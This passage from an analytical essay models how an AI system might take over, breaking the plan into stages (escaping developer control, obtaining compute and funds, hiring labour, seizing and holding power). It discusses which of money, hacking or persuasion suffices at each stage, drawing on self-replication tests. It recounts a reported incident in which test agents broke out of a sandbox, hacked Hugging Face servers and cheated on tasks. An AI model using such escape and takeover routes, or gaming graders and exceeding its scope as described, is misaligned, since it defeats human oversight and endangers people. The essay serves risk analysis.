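When r is negative, one route can raise the result only up to a ceiling. At r = −1, even unlimited money would only raise the result from 2.20 to 2.40. The ceiling is much higher when r is closer to zero. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* plots r = −0.2 for AI research, with computing power fixed and research labour growing. With that exponent, unlimited money would raise the result for the system in the table from 3.04 to about 14.5. A system can therefore gain a lot by improving its best route, even at a stage that needs every route.

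If r is zero or negative, F is zero whenever any route is at zero, so every such stage passes the zeroing test for weakest-link, even though most are milder than the pure minimum. If r is positive, one route alone always achieves something, but it may not be enough. If a stage requires a result of 4 and the system has only money, it would need a level of 36 at r = ½, 12 at r = 1 and about 7 at r = 2. An analyst who thinks the system could not get past 10 should conclude that money alone is enough only at r = 2.

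No value of r reproduces the "any two" pattern, because at every value either all the routes are essential or a large enough amount of one is enough. For that pattern and the other uneven ones, the analyst should keep the ANDs and ORs and use the formula only within the parts where a smooth trade-off makes sense.

### Weak links in production

Kremer (1993) uses the same mathematics in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* to help explain why some countries are so much richer than others. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because its O-rings malfunctioned in the cold. In his model, a worker's quality is the average fraction of the product's value that survives the worker's task, and the workers' qualities are multiplied together. Three workers with qualities of 0.9 preserve 73% of the value on average. If one of them has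 a quality of 0.5 instead, they preserve about 41%.

When inputs multiply, improving one adds more value if the others are good. If the first two workers have qualities of 0.9, raising the third from 0.5 to 0.6 preserves 8% more of the product's full value, but if the first two have qualities of 0.5, it preserves only 2.5% more. Kremer concludes that firms with good workers in most jobs will pay the most to get a good one in the last job. An AI system that was already strong in two routes would have a similar reason to work on the third.

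Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply weak links to economic growth. They assume an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, which corresponds to r ≈ −2.3. With that exponent, doubling the strongest of the levels 9, 4 and 1 would improve the result by only about 0.2%. They support this assumption by noting that computers' share of income in American private business fell from around 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to 3.0% while computing power grew enormously, as one would expect if more computing power could not easily replace the other things a business needs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also treats the tasks within AI research as weak links, but this is an assumption of its model, not a finding.

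In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links will slow the economic benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damaging one link of a chain can be very harmful. His example is someone using a powerful AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. These weak links are in society, while those at a weakest-link stage are in the attacker's own plan. So a system could do enormous damage by breaking one link in the economy and still fail to take over because its plan lacked one route.

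None of this tells an analyst which exponent to use for a takeover plan, and estimating one is hard even with good records. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether researchers and computing power can replace each other in AI research, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they measured computing power directly, they got an elasticity of 2.58, which means that the two replace each other easily (r ≈ 0.6). When they measured it by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the elasticity of a pure minimum. The gap between the two results came from the choice of what to count as the input, although the data were also rough and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always split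 its computing power between research and training in the same proportion.

Someone analysing a takeover stage has no such data and faces the same choice, since "money" could mean a bank balance or the number of useful things it can buy. The sensible course is to try several exponents and see whether the conclusion changes. When the weights are equal, the sign of r is enough to determine which route gains most from doubling. It is the weakest route if r is negative and the strongest if r is positive.

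### When money can buy the other routes

A system might convert one route into another. In the building with three obstacles in a row, money can replace persuasion if the guard takes bribes, and it can replace cyber access too if somebody sells the code for the lock. The stage then changes from "M and C and P" to "M". It becomes fully best-shot if persuasion and cyber access can also be converted into money, so that a persuasive visitor could talk a friend into paying for everything and a hacker could raise the money with stolen access. The analyst should therefore run the zeroing test twice, first with conversion forbidden and then with it allowed.

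The effect of conversion depends on the price. In a pure weakest-link stage with the same levels of 9 for money and 4 and 1 for the other two routes, the result without conversion is 1. If raising either of the other routes by one unit costs one unit of money, the system can spend 4.33 units to bring all three routes to 4.67, which is the average in the table. At two units of money each, the result is 3.67, and at ten it is only 1.73, although the structure of the stage is the same.

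A system that starts with 9 in money and nothing else reaches 3 if the price is one, 1.8 if it is two and 0.43 if it is ten. Whether money alone is enough depends on the result the stage requires, as it did with the formula. The price may also rise as the system buys more, and some things may not be for sale at the quality needed. Kremer similarly assumes in his model that two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one.

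Delay also limits conversion, because finding a seller or hiring a specialist takes time, and an affordable purchase is useless if the opportunity has passed by the time it is complete. Conversion can remove two requirements from a stage, but it makes the plan harder to conceal, because every seller or helper might notice something. If each of 20 deals independently had a 3% chance of revealing the plan, the chance of completing all of them unnoticed would be about 54%.

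Development economics suggests that conversion deserves this much attention. Jones's 2010 paper describes a sock factory in a poor country, which can fail because it lacks machines, spare parts, electricity, thread or a licence. Rich countries usually have enough substitutes to prevent such problems, and Jones finds that weak links often matter less than one might expect once he allows for substitution. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and workers can replace each other within a task, but the tasks are weak links, so improving the machines helps little unless they also take over more tasks. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. They identified the automated tasks by querying ChatGPT, a step they call heroic, so the figure is uncertain. By analogy, a system with plenty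 of money may gain more from finding new things that money can replace than from getting more money.

### Specialising or balancing

These rules imply different ways for a planner to spend its resources. If cᵢ is the cost of developing route i by one unit, and r is below 1, the best plan sets the levels in proportion to

(wᵢ/cᵢ)^(1/(1 − r)).

When r is very negative, the exponent 1/(1 − r) is close to zero, so the levels are nearly equal regardless of cost. As r approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and the planner puts almost everything into the route with the lowest cost relative to its weight. When r is 1 or more, the planner puts everything into one route.

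This example uses the earlier costs of 1 for money, 3 for cyber access and 5 for persuasion, with equal weights. The planner starts from nothing and has a budget of 90.

| r | Spent on money | Spent on cyber access | Spent on persuasion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 10.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| −1 | 18.1 | 31.4 | 40.5 | 10.9 |
| 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 12.2 |
| ½ | 58.7 | 19.6 | 11.7 | 15.3 |
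| 1 | 90.0 | 0 | 0 | 30.0 |
| Maximum | 90.0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0 |

At a pure weakest-link stage, balancing the levels means spending more than half the budget on persuasion, because it is the most expensive route to develop.

For a system that already has levels of 9, 4 and 1, the best investment depends on how much a small improvement in each route would add and what it would cost. At r = −1, a small improvement in persuasion adds 81 times as much as an equal improvement in money, so persuasion is the better investment even if it costs five times as much. At r = 2, money adds nine times as much as persuasion and also costs less.

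Concentrating resources can also help in providing public goods. In a best-shot example from Cornes and Hartley, two people have 8 units of income each, and one provides 4 units of a public good while the other provides none. If the provider gives the other person 4 units of income instead, that person then has 12 and provides 6 units of the good, and both are better off. A planner can likewise move resources to its best route, without having to persuade anyone to accept the transfer.

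At a weakest-link stage, progress in one route should free resources for the rest. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker with a fixed amount of time and several tasks whose qualities multiply together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the others and does them better. They warn that averaging the tasks' exposure to automation is misleading about the worker's prospects, which depend on which bottlenecks remain. Averaging an AI system's scores for money, hacking and persuasion would be misleading for the same reason.

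Conversion can make a planner specialise even at a weakest-link stage. With the costs above, raising all three routes by one unit takes 9 units of resources. If the system could buy a unit of either cyber access or persuasion for 2 units of money, it would need only 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and it would put all its effort into making money. The budget of 90 would then achieve a result of 18 instead of 10. The system would still fail as soon as people stopped selling it the other two, though someone watching it concentrate on money might conclude that it needed nothing else.

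## Stages that any one route can complete

The stages of the takeover plan most likely to be best-shot are running outside the developer's control, obtaining funds and computing power, and obtaining labour, because a system could do each in several ways. Carlsmith lists many of the ways to obtain the resources involved, and the table sorts them by route.

| | Money | Cyber access | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
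| Computing power | Rent or buy it | Hack into it | (none listed) |
| Funds | Invest, or sell goods and services | Steal them | Influence wealthy people |
| Labour | Pay people | Take over automated factories, vehicles or drones | Promise, persuade or coerce |

Persuasion could fill the empty cell too, since the owner of some computers might agree to lend them.

Such a list shows the alternatives at an OR node but not what each one requires. Renting a car, for example, requires both money and a driving licence. The analyst therefore has to examine the AND node beneath each alternative and check whether the extra requirements require a second route.

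### Running outside the developer's control

To escape by cyber access alone, a system has to get past the barriers around it, copy its weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model) and find another computer that can run them. This is an AND node because all three tasks must succeed, but each is a form of cyber access, so that one route can be enough. If the weights stay behind, the system may still do a lot of harm outside, but the developer can switch it off.

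A system could also stay on its developer's computers and run there without permission. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a report on whether AI systems can already start such "rogue deployments" inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that models might grab extra computing power because training rewards them for convincing people, by whatever means they can find, that they have solved a problem. METR saw agents routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks. A rogue deployment needs no outside computer, but the developer can inspect and unplug the machines it runs on.

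Persuasion alone is enough if the system convinces somebody to release it. That person needs access to the weights and a computer to run them on, but the system doesn't have to obtain either itself. A developer can make this harder by requiring several people to approve any copying of the weights. The system would then have to convince all of them, which takes more persuasion but still no money or hacking.

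Money is the weakest candidate. A system could bribe an employee only with funds that the developer could not freeze, and a system still under control will rarely have any. The pattern for this stage is therefore usually "C or P", where either of those two routes is enough. The stage is fully best-shot only for a system that already has its own money.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and they can't recall the copies. For these open-weight models, the stage is therefore complete on the day of release, although whoever runs a copy can still switch it off.

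### Obtaining funds and computing power

An accepted identity is the equivalent of the driving licence here. A cloud provider, which rents out computers over the internet, requires payment and may also require proof of identity.

However, a rich person who can't drive can hire a driver. In the same way, a system might pay someone to be the customer, take over an existing customer's account, or persuade a customer to share one. The AND node beneath renting has an OR node beneath it in turn:

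renting = M and (M or C or P) = M.

So the identity check does not bring in a second route, as long as the system can pay for a stand-in. Now suppose that providers check who is really using the computers, and that paid stand-ins no longer work. Then

renting = M and (C or P).

If sellers of hardware check equally carefully, buying has the same structure. Adding the options of hacking computers and borrowing them gives

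computing power = C or P or (M and (C or P)) = C or P.

Strict identity checks would remove money from the three routes that can complete this stage and leave the other two unchanged. Any system that could pass the checks would already have another route that was enough without money.

Funds raise the same problem as computers, because a system that has earned or stolen money still has to be able to spend it, and it can't if the bank has frozen the account. AISI's tests of AI models, described in the next part of this section, include the know-your-customer checks that people must pass to use financial services.

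Carlsmith also mentions manufacturing computing power, but this is hardly a separate alternative. He points out that a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars and may take a long time to build. The factory would also need a large workforce, so a system that could manufacture its own chips would already have achieved most of what it needed the chips for.

The amount of computing power a model needs also matters. A small model can run on one or two specialised chips, which a system might find on a single hacked server, but the most capable models need more. Bollinger and colleagues argue that frontier AI reasoning goes through a small number of cloud providers worldwide, which makes traffic to those providers the most reliable place to look for an escaped agent. Billing and procurement records could supply further evidence. They add that an agent running entirely on local hardware is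 much less visible to outsiders. This stage is therefore best-shot for a small model, and cyber access alone is a realistic way to complete it. For a very large model, cyber access is enough only if the system can use data-centre hardware for a long time without the hardware's owners noticing.

### Tests of self-replication

METR combined many of these tasks in its 2024 "rogue replication" threat model. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. AI companies have since given autonomous replication less weight in their own policies. Anthropic at first listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, then reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026.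 OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether a model can be released.

In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, which has 20 groups of tasks in four areas: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying a model onto it, and keeping the copy running. The tasks include passing identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at getting money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves and keep the copies running.

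These results are easy to overrate because the tasks are simplified versions of the real ones. AISI thought at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to do everything in sequence and stay undetected. Some of the scores are also generous. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups, but they count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. By that measure, a model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts at each task would be expected to score about 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰).

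RepliBench also scores each ability separately, so it cannot show whether a model could complete the whole AND node. Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research tested this in 2026 by instructing models to break into a server, copy an AI model onto it and start the copy running. When runs in which the model refused are excluded, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 6% of attempts and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81%. The success rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on one chip, also reached 33%.

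Qwen3.5-122B, a larger open-weight model, took full control of the server in 64% of runs but produced a working copy in only 19%, so hacking was the easier part. In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B received a single instruction on a computer in Canada and copied itself to a machine in the United States. The copies then continued the chain to Finland and India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help.

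The researchers made the job easy. Each server had one simple flaw, no other defences and chips that could run the model, so the models did not have to search for suitable hardware. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights rather than their own, which stay on their developers' computers. The experiment therefore did not test whether they could obtain their own weights, a crucial part of escaping.

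Such a system could spread even if most of its attacks failed. In separate runs with the larger Qwen model, copies reproduced in 9% of attempts at the second link of the chain and 6% at the third. At 6%, a copy that could attack 17 similar servers before someone removed it would leave about one successor on average, since 17 × 0.06 ≈ 1. With more attempts, the number of copies would tend to grow. Growth therefore depends as much on how quickly defenders remove copies as on how often each attack works.

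### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had asked many copies of its models, working as agents, to find and exploit flaws in software. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work separately, but they could reach an internal service for installing software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how they exploited flaws in this service to reach the internet and also used the service as a message board.

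Agents that were stuck on their tasks began looking for the answers elsewhere. On 10 July, one found Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online, and shared them. Over the next few days the agents combined these with previously unknown flaws, ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI's security team received an alert on 19 July and began stopping the test runs. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the intrusion.

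This is close to a natural version of the zeroing test, because the agents got this far almost entirely through cyber access. OpenAI reports no payments by them, and they made little effort to persuade people. When one agent suggested politely e-mailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another rejected the idea.

However, the agents completed only part of the plan. OpenAI could still stop them by ending the test runs, so they had not left its control as the first stage requires, even though nobody stopped them for more than a week after they regained internet access. They also had little need for money because OpenAI was paying for the computers they ran on. They pooled the computing power of separate test runs, but an escaped system would have had to replace all of that computing power. The incident is strong evidence that cyber access alone can get a system into other people's computers,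 but much weaker evidence that it can keep a large system running there.

### The assigned task and the weak sandbox

An obvious objection is that the agents' behavior does not resemble a takeover plan, because they were only trying to do their job. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI had asked for hacking and had switched off some safeguards. Most of the agents already had the correct answers and carried on because they wrongly believed that the grading also checked how they had found them.

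That is a good reason not to treat the incident as proof that AI systems want power. But this stage concerns what a system that does want power could achieve with cyber access, and the incident shows that agents can get past security, whatever their motive. The agents' assignment doesn't fully explain their behavior either. Bouke quotes METR's finding that they "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope". According to OpenAI, some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Others refused to take part.

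A stronger objection is that the sandbox, the isolated test environment, was weak. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. It also says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it was not monitoring these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

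The test itself made things worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

He also examined 22 incidents in which AI agents went beyond their permitted limits or tried to. In 20, the environment allowed the action to take effect, and in 19 the agent had open internet access. But we can't infer from these figures how often barriers work, because blocked attempts seldom lead to incident reports.

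A careful developer could have made the escape much harder, so a system would need more cyber ability to escape a well-guarded test than it needed here. The break-in at Hugging Face is different, because there the agents overcame the defences of a real company that had no part in the test. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within weeks.

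Some people suspected OpenAI of exaggerating. In *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that investors take the company's stories about dangerous models as signs that the models are powerful. However, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted its involvement, and two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent analysis. OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), so the evidence for the agents' final week inside OpenAI's network comes mainly from the company.

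### Obtaining labour

Carlsmith's four ways of getting people to work come down to two routes, money and persuasion, since promises and coercion count as persuasion here.

To hire someone for a task, an AI needs money, a worker who receives and follows its instructions, and a way to pay them, which may involve another identity check. Businesses do this every day with workers they never meet, and it takes no unusual persuasive talent. An AI with money should therefore be able to get ordinary jobs done, such as delivering a package or installing a computer. Hiring will be harder when the work is illegal or needs rare skills, because fewer people will accept.

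Persuasion can also be enough, but someone who works for a promised wage will stop if it never arrives. A system without money would therefore need promises that people don't expect it to keep soon, or a cause that they believe in. Its volunteers would also have to supply their own materials. Religious and political movements show that this is possible. Coercion needs a second route unless the system bluffs. Blackmail requires a damaging secret, which the system might have to obtain by hacking, and a physical threat requires force, which the system does not have until a later stage.

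With cyber access alone, an AI system can command only machines. Carlsmith expects infrastructure to be much easier for an AI system to control if it is automated than if it needs human workers, and thinks there may be much more automated infrastructure by the time such systems exist. He regards general-purpose robots as especially important. For now, people load, repair and move most machines, so a system that could hack anything but couldn't pay or persuade anyone would get little physical work done. The Hugging Face agents divided up their work, but only among themselves and on computers. RepliBench and the Palisade experiments don't test this stage, so the conclusion about labour is based mostly on reasoning.

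| Stage | Enough alone | Enough alone in some cases | Usual pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running outside the developer's control | Cyber access, persuasion | Money, if the developer cannot freeze it | C or P |
| Obtaining funds and computing power | Cyber access, persuasion, money | | M or C or P |
| Obtaining labour | Money, persuasion | Cyber access, if machines can do the work | M or P |

Only the stage of obtaining funds and computing power is fully best-shot, and strict identity checks could take money out of that one. None of the three needs two routes together. A plan has to get through all of them, however, and if success with a route carries over from one stage to the next, they combine as

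(C or P) and (M or C or P) and (M or P) = P or (C and M).

Leaving concealment aside, the system needs no more than either persuasion alone or cyber access and money to complete this part of the plan. Cyber access would let the system escape and find computers, but it would then need money to hire people. If it can use that access to steal the money, cyber access alone is enough.

### Amodei's warning and cyber access alone

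Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a reason to take that last possibility seriously. According to Veiga, he warned on 12 September 2026 that AI agents working as a swarm could become able to seize the internet within six to twelve months if companies did not spend more time on safeguards. Such a swarm would resemble a botnet, a large group of hijacked computers under one controller, except that AI agents would do the controlling and spreading.

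If Amodei is right, cyber access alone could soon complete the first two stages on a huge scale. Identity checks would do little to prevent this, because the swarm would not be anyone's customer. The swarm also would not need to be good at persuasion at these stages.

Veiga's forecast is conditional and covers only March to September 2027. He notes that there is no widely accepted estimate of when this might happen. The evidence so far supports parts of the forecast. The Palisade experiments showed models copying themselves from machine to machine, but only through servers with easily exploited flaws. The Hugging Face agents got past real defences, but they were running on OpenAI's hardware. A swarm would have to copy itself between machines and get past real defences at the same time.

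A swarm would also need computers powerful enough to run its models. In the Palisade tests, even the smaller models used a data-centre chip, and most phones and household computers have nothing comparable. A swarm could still use those devices to relay messages or launch attacks. The hardware requirement may fall, because small models are improving quickly. One Qwen model never copied itself in those tests, but its successor, with the same number of parameters, did so in 13% of attempts.

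Hiring people would still require turning stolen money into wages, which depends on working banks and payment services that people trust. A swarm that openly seized the internet might wreck the payment system it needed, so it would do better at this stage by seizing less of the internet.

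## Stages that need several routes together

A system that has escaped, found computers and hired workers still can't make anyone obey it. To complete the plan, it has to gain control of institutions and physical systems that can coerce people, then keep that control when people try to take it back. In both stages, opponents may refuse its money, lock it out of their computers or stop listening to it, so these are the stages most likely to be weakest-link.

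### RAND's four requirements for extinction

The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, found such a structure in 2025 when it studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to refute it. They considered only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to.

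The team examined three threats. It concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI somehow launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens might come closer to killing everyone, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The third threat was malicious geoengineering, or deliberately changing the climate to do harm. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report calls this a true extinction threat but says it is unclear how AI would help bring it about.

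From these cases, the team drew four requirements:

- The AI has the objective of causing extinction.
- It controls the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical factories.
- It can persuade people to help, and hide what it is doing for long enough.
- It can keep going without people to maintain it.

The team thought an AI that lacked any of these four would fail. It judged extinction very hard to achieve but not impossible, and thought someone might build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer supports more safety research but opposes halting AI development as a precaution.

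As a tree, this is an AND node with four branches, and only one of them, persuasion, is among the three routes. Another branch, the objective, is the propensity that an analysis of takeover plans assumes. Control of physical systems is a stage, and running without maintainers is a way of solving the labour problem. Money, another of the three routes, does not appear.

Each scenario also has looser requirements than the combined list. In The Sociable's summary, the pathogen scenario requires either human help or generally capable robots, so an AI with such robots would not need to persuade people to do the physical work. The minimum list for geoengineering leaves out the ability to keep running without human maintainers, perhaps because people would survive for a long time on a slowly warming planet.

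The Existential Risk Observatory, one of the groups behind TakeOverBench, replied that conquerors seldom kill everyone and instead show enough strength to make people give up. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by simpler means and at its own pace.

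This is a good objection to treating RAND's three scenarios as the only ways an AI could cause extinction, but it does not make the earlier part of the plan easier. Germany already had an army in the Netherlands, and soldiers to occupy the country afterwards. An AI would need some equivalent, and would still have to learn to manage without human maintainers before the last of them died.

Extinction is also a narrower goal than takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish it from permanent disempowerment, in which people might stay alive and even prosper. They warn that evidence for one step of a pathway does not support the whole pathway. An AI that had taken over could keep people alive to run the power stations, but those people could rebel, so it would have to hold its position against them for as long as they existed. RAND's list therefore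 omits a requirement of takeover, keeping control over surviving people, and includes the ability to manage without people, which a takeover may not need.

### Taking over a state that people run

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) analyses how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a country. The plotters it considers are mainly heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies, who start with authority that an escaped AI would lack. The obstacles they face are still a good guide to what an AI would face. Even dictators depend on soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out decisions and a workforce to keep the economy going.

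Money alone looks too weak for this stage. An AI could try to bribe officers, but any of them might report the offer, and the government could then freeze the funds. It could use cyber access to turn off a power station, but not to make soldiers arrest anyone. Forethought considers today's militaries vulnerable to cyberattack, but says their automated systems are not autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to produce a coup.

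Persuasion comes closest to working alone, because whoever wins over the soldiers also gets their weapons. The AI system might not have to convince most of them. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of it, and that plotters often discourage opposition by making success look inevitable. This can work because each soldier has to guess what the others will do. In mature democracies, soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect the same of their colleagues, which makes a coup hard to start.

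The system therefore has to change many people's expectations at about the same time, while the government is still paying its troops and giving them orders. Money could keep waverers neutral, and cyber access could disrupt the government's communications. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack an AI adviser that most of the military uses. It then tells everyone that the coup already has broad support, and the hack matters only because people believe this.

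This stage is best described today as P and (M or C), meaning that persuasion is essential and needs support from either money or cyber access. This is a judgement about what is realistic, and an extraordinarily persuasive system might get its followers to supply the money and access. If such conversion is allowed, the pattern becomes just P. The system with levels of 9 in money, 4 in cyber access and 1 in persuasion scores 1 under either pattern.

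Coercion through physical systems also requires several routes. Cutting off a city's electricity does harm, but it coerces people only if they believe the power will come back when they comply. An AI therefore needs cyber access to cut the supply and persuasion to make the demand credible. Even then, the threat fails if engineers can run the grid by hand.

Seizing one country would not complete the stage if the aim is control over practically all of humanity. Forethought suggests that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could eventually lead to control of the rest of the world, because rapid progress might give that country an overwhelming advantage. Without such an advantage, the system would have to seize other countries too, and their governments would have seen what happened in the first.

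### When machines replace soldiers

If a military replaces its soldiers with autonomous machines, a coup no longer needs the soldiers' consent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists political subversion, hidden backdoors, instructions from insiders and cyberattack as ways to take over such a force, and adds that a group outside government might even build a new one from scratch. Subversion works through persuasion, insiders might respond to persuasion or bribes, and backdoors and cyberattacks are forms of cyber access. Building a new force depends mostly on money.

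If each of these could work alone, the pattern would change from P and (M or C) to M or C or P. The system with levels of 9, 4 and 1 would then go from a result of 1 to 9 without improving at anything. Money is the least certain of the three, because a private army needs factories and materials as well as funds. If money were not enough on its own, the pattern would be C or P and the result would be 4, still much better than 1.

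Cyber access is enough only if the attacker can get into many machines. Forethought thinks this is possible because one company's AI might design most military systems and, if rushed, reuse the same software across them, so a few flaws would give access to most of them. If several developers built the systems independently, the attacker would have to break into each kind separately, which would create an AND node inside the cyber route.

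Automation would also remove a human safeguard, since soldiers sometimes refuse orders they think are wrong. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons could allow this kind of disobedience. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law, which might restore some of the safeguard against a president who gave an illegal order. This training would do less against an attacker who had replaced the software that refuses illegal orders.

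All this depends on machines that can fully replace soldiers, which Forethought stresses would need abilities far beyond those of AI in 2025. It expects militaries to be cautious about automation but to adopt it anyway under pressure from rivals. The structure could change well before machines replace every soldier, since a few automated battalions might be enough to seize power if other units did not intervene.

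### Holding control against correction

Once the system is in power, its opponents know what has happened. For as long as anyone tries to remove it, it has to both stop them and keep its own machines running.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme ways governments could respond to a dangerous AI that has spread around the world: setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet or deploying specialised AI tools against it. A pulse or an internet shutdown would also harm the people who ordered it, so the AI is safer from both if people depend on the same infrastructure.

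An institution can become dependent on an AI system without a break-in. In a hypothetical case from Bollinger and colleagues, a defence ministry gives an AI system access to its inventories, budgets and transport networks. The system starts rerouting supplies according to its own threat assessments, and its explanations satisfy its overseers. After six months, the overseers can hardly override it without disrupting operations. The case shows how an institution might lose the ability to correct a system that it installed itself. However, this system still can't order anyone to fight, and the main result is that some front-line positions run short of supplies.

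A system that has openly seized power can't rely on such permission. Its opponents want it off their computers, so continuing to run there counts as cyber access. Having bought a data centre doesn't help much if they no longer recognise the purchase. The system also needs workers to repair power lines, replace chips and do many other jobs. Many might keep working for their wages, but some would refuse on principle. The system would have to win them over or threaten them, and both count as persuasion.

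If conversion is forbidden, holding control therefore requires money, cyber access and persuasion together. It is the only one of the five stages that today looks like a true weakest-link stage. Persuasion might replace the other two if enough people became loyal to the system, because loyal engineers could defend its computers and loyal workers could accept little or no pay. Money is a poorer substitute because it buys only what people are willing to sell, and by this stage they know that the buyer is the AI system.

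### Replacing the people who maintain the machines

This verdict rests largely on the system's need for human workers. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson says that powerful AI might replace the parts of society whose cooperation a country needs to function well. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR proposes a milestone for the extreme case: a self-sufficient AI population, which could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human dropped dead. It would need machines to mine materials, make chips and maintain the power supply. Cotra argues that AI systems would need to reach this point before killing everyone, but might take over and stay in control while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

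Today, AIs would depend on a great many people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when that will change, and Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of workers. The number matters because any of these workers might refuse. If one in a hundred stopped work, a system that needed 20 million people would have to replace 200,000, while one that needed 1,000 would have to replace ten. Cotra points out that at such small numbers, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

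Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has reported on robots and self-driving cars, puts the chance within twenty years below 10%, and his median estimate is fifty years. They disagree mainly about what is holding robots back. Cotra suspects the bigger problem is robots' "brains", which are improving fast. Lee points to robot hands that can't match human touch and to the cost of breakdowns and repairs. He expects robots to do 95% to 99% of many jobs and people to do the rest. Because each site, such as a mine in Chile, would need its own people, the total number of remaining workers would be large.

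Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee believes that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks still there. Cotra replies that companies will have a strong financial reason to train AI on this work, and that more intelligent systems could learn by trial and error. Lee's point is strongest if the workers vanish suddenly, because an AI system that kept them on could learn from them first.

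Lee also describes a halfway case in which an AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out. He thinks this would be technically possible at least a decade before robots could replace human workers, though he hopes people wouldn't accept it. The AI would still need obedient workers, but they would no longer have to be skilled, so it could hire from a larger pool and might have to do less persuading.

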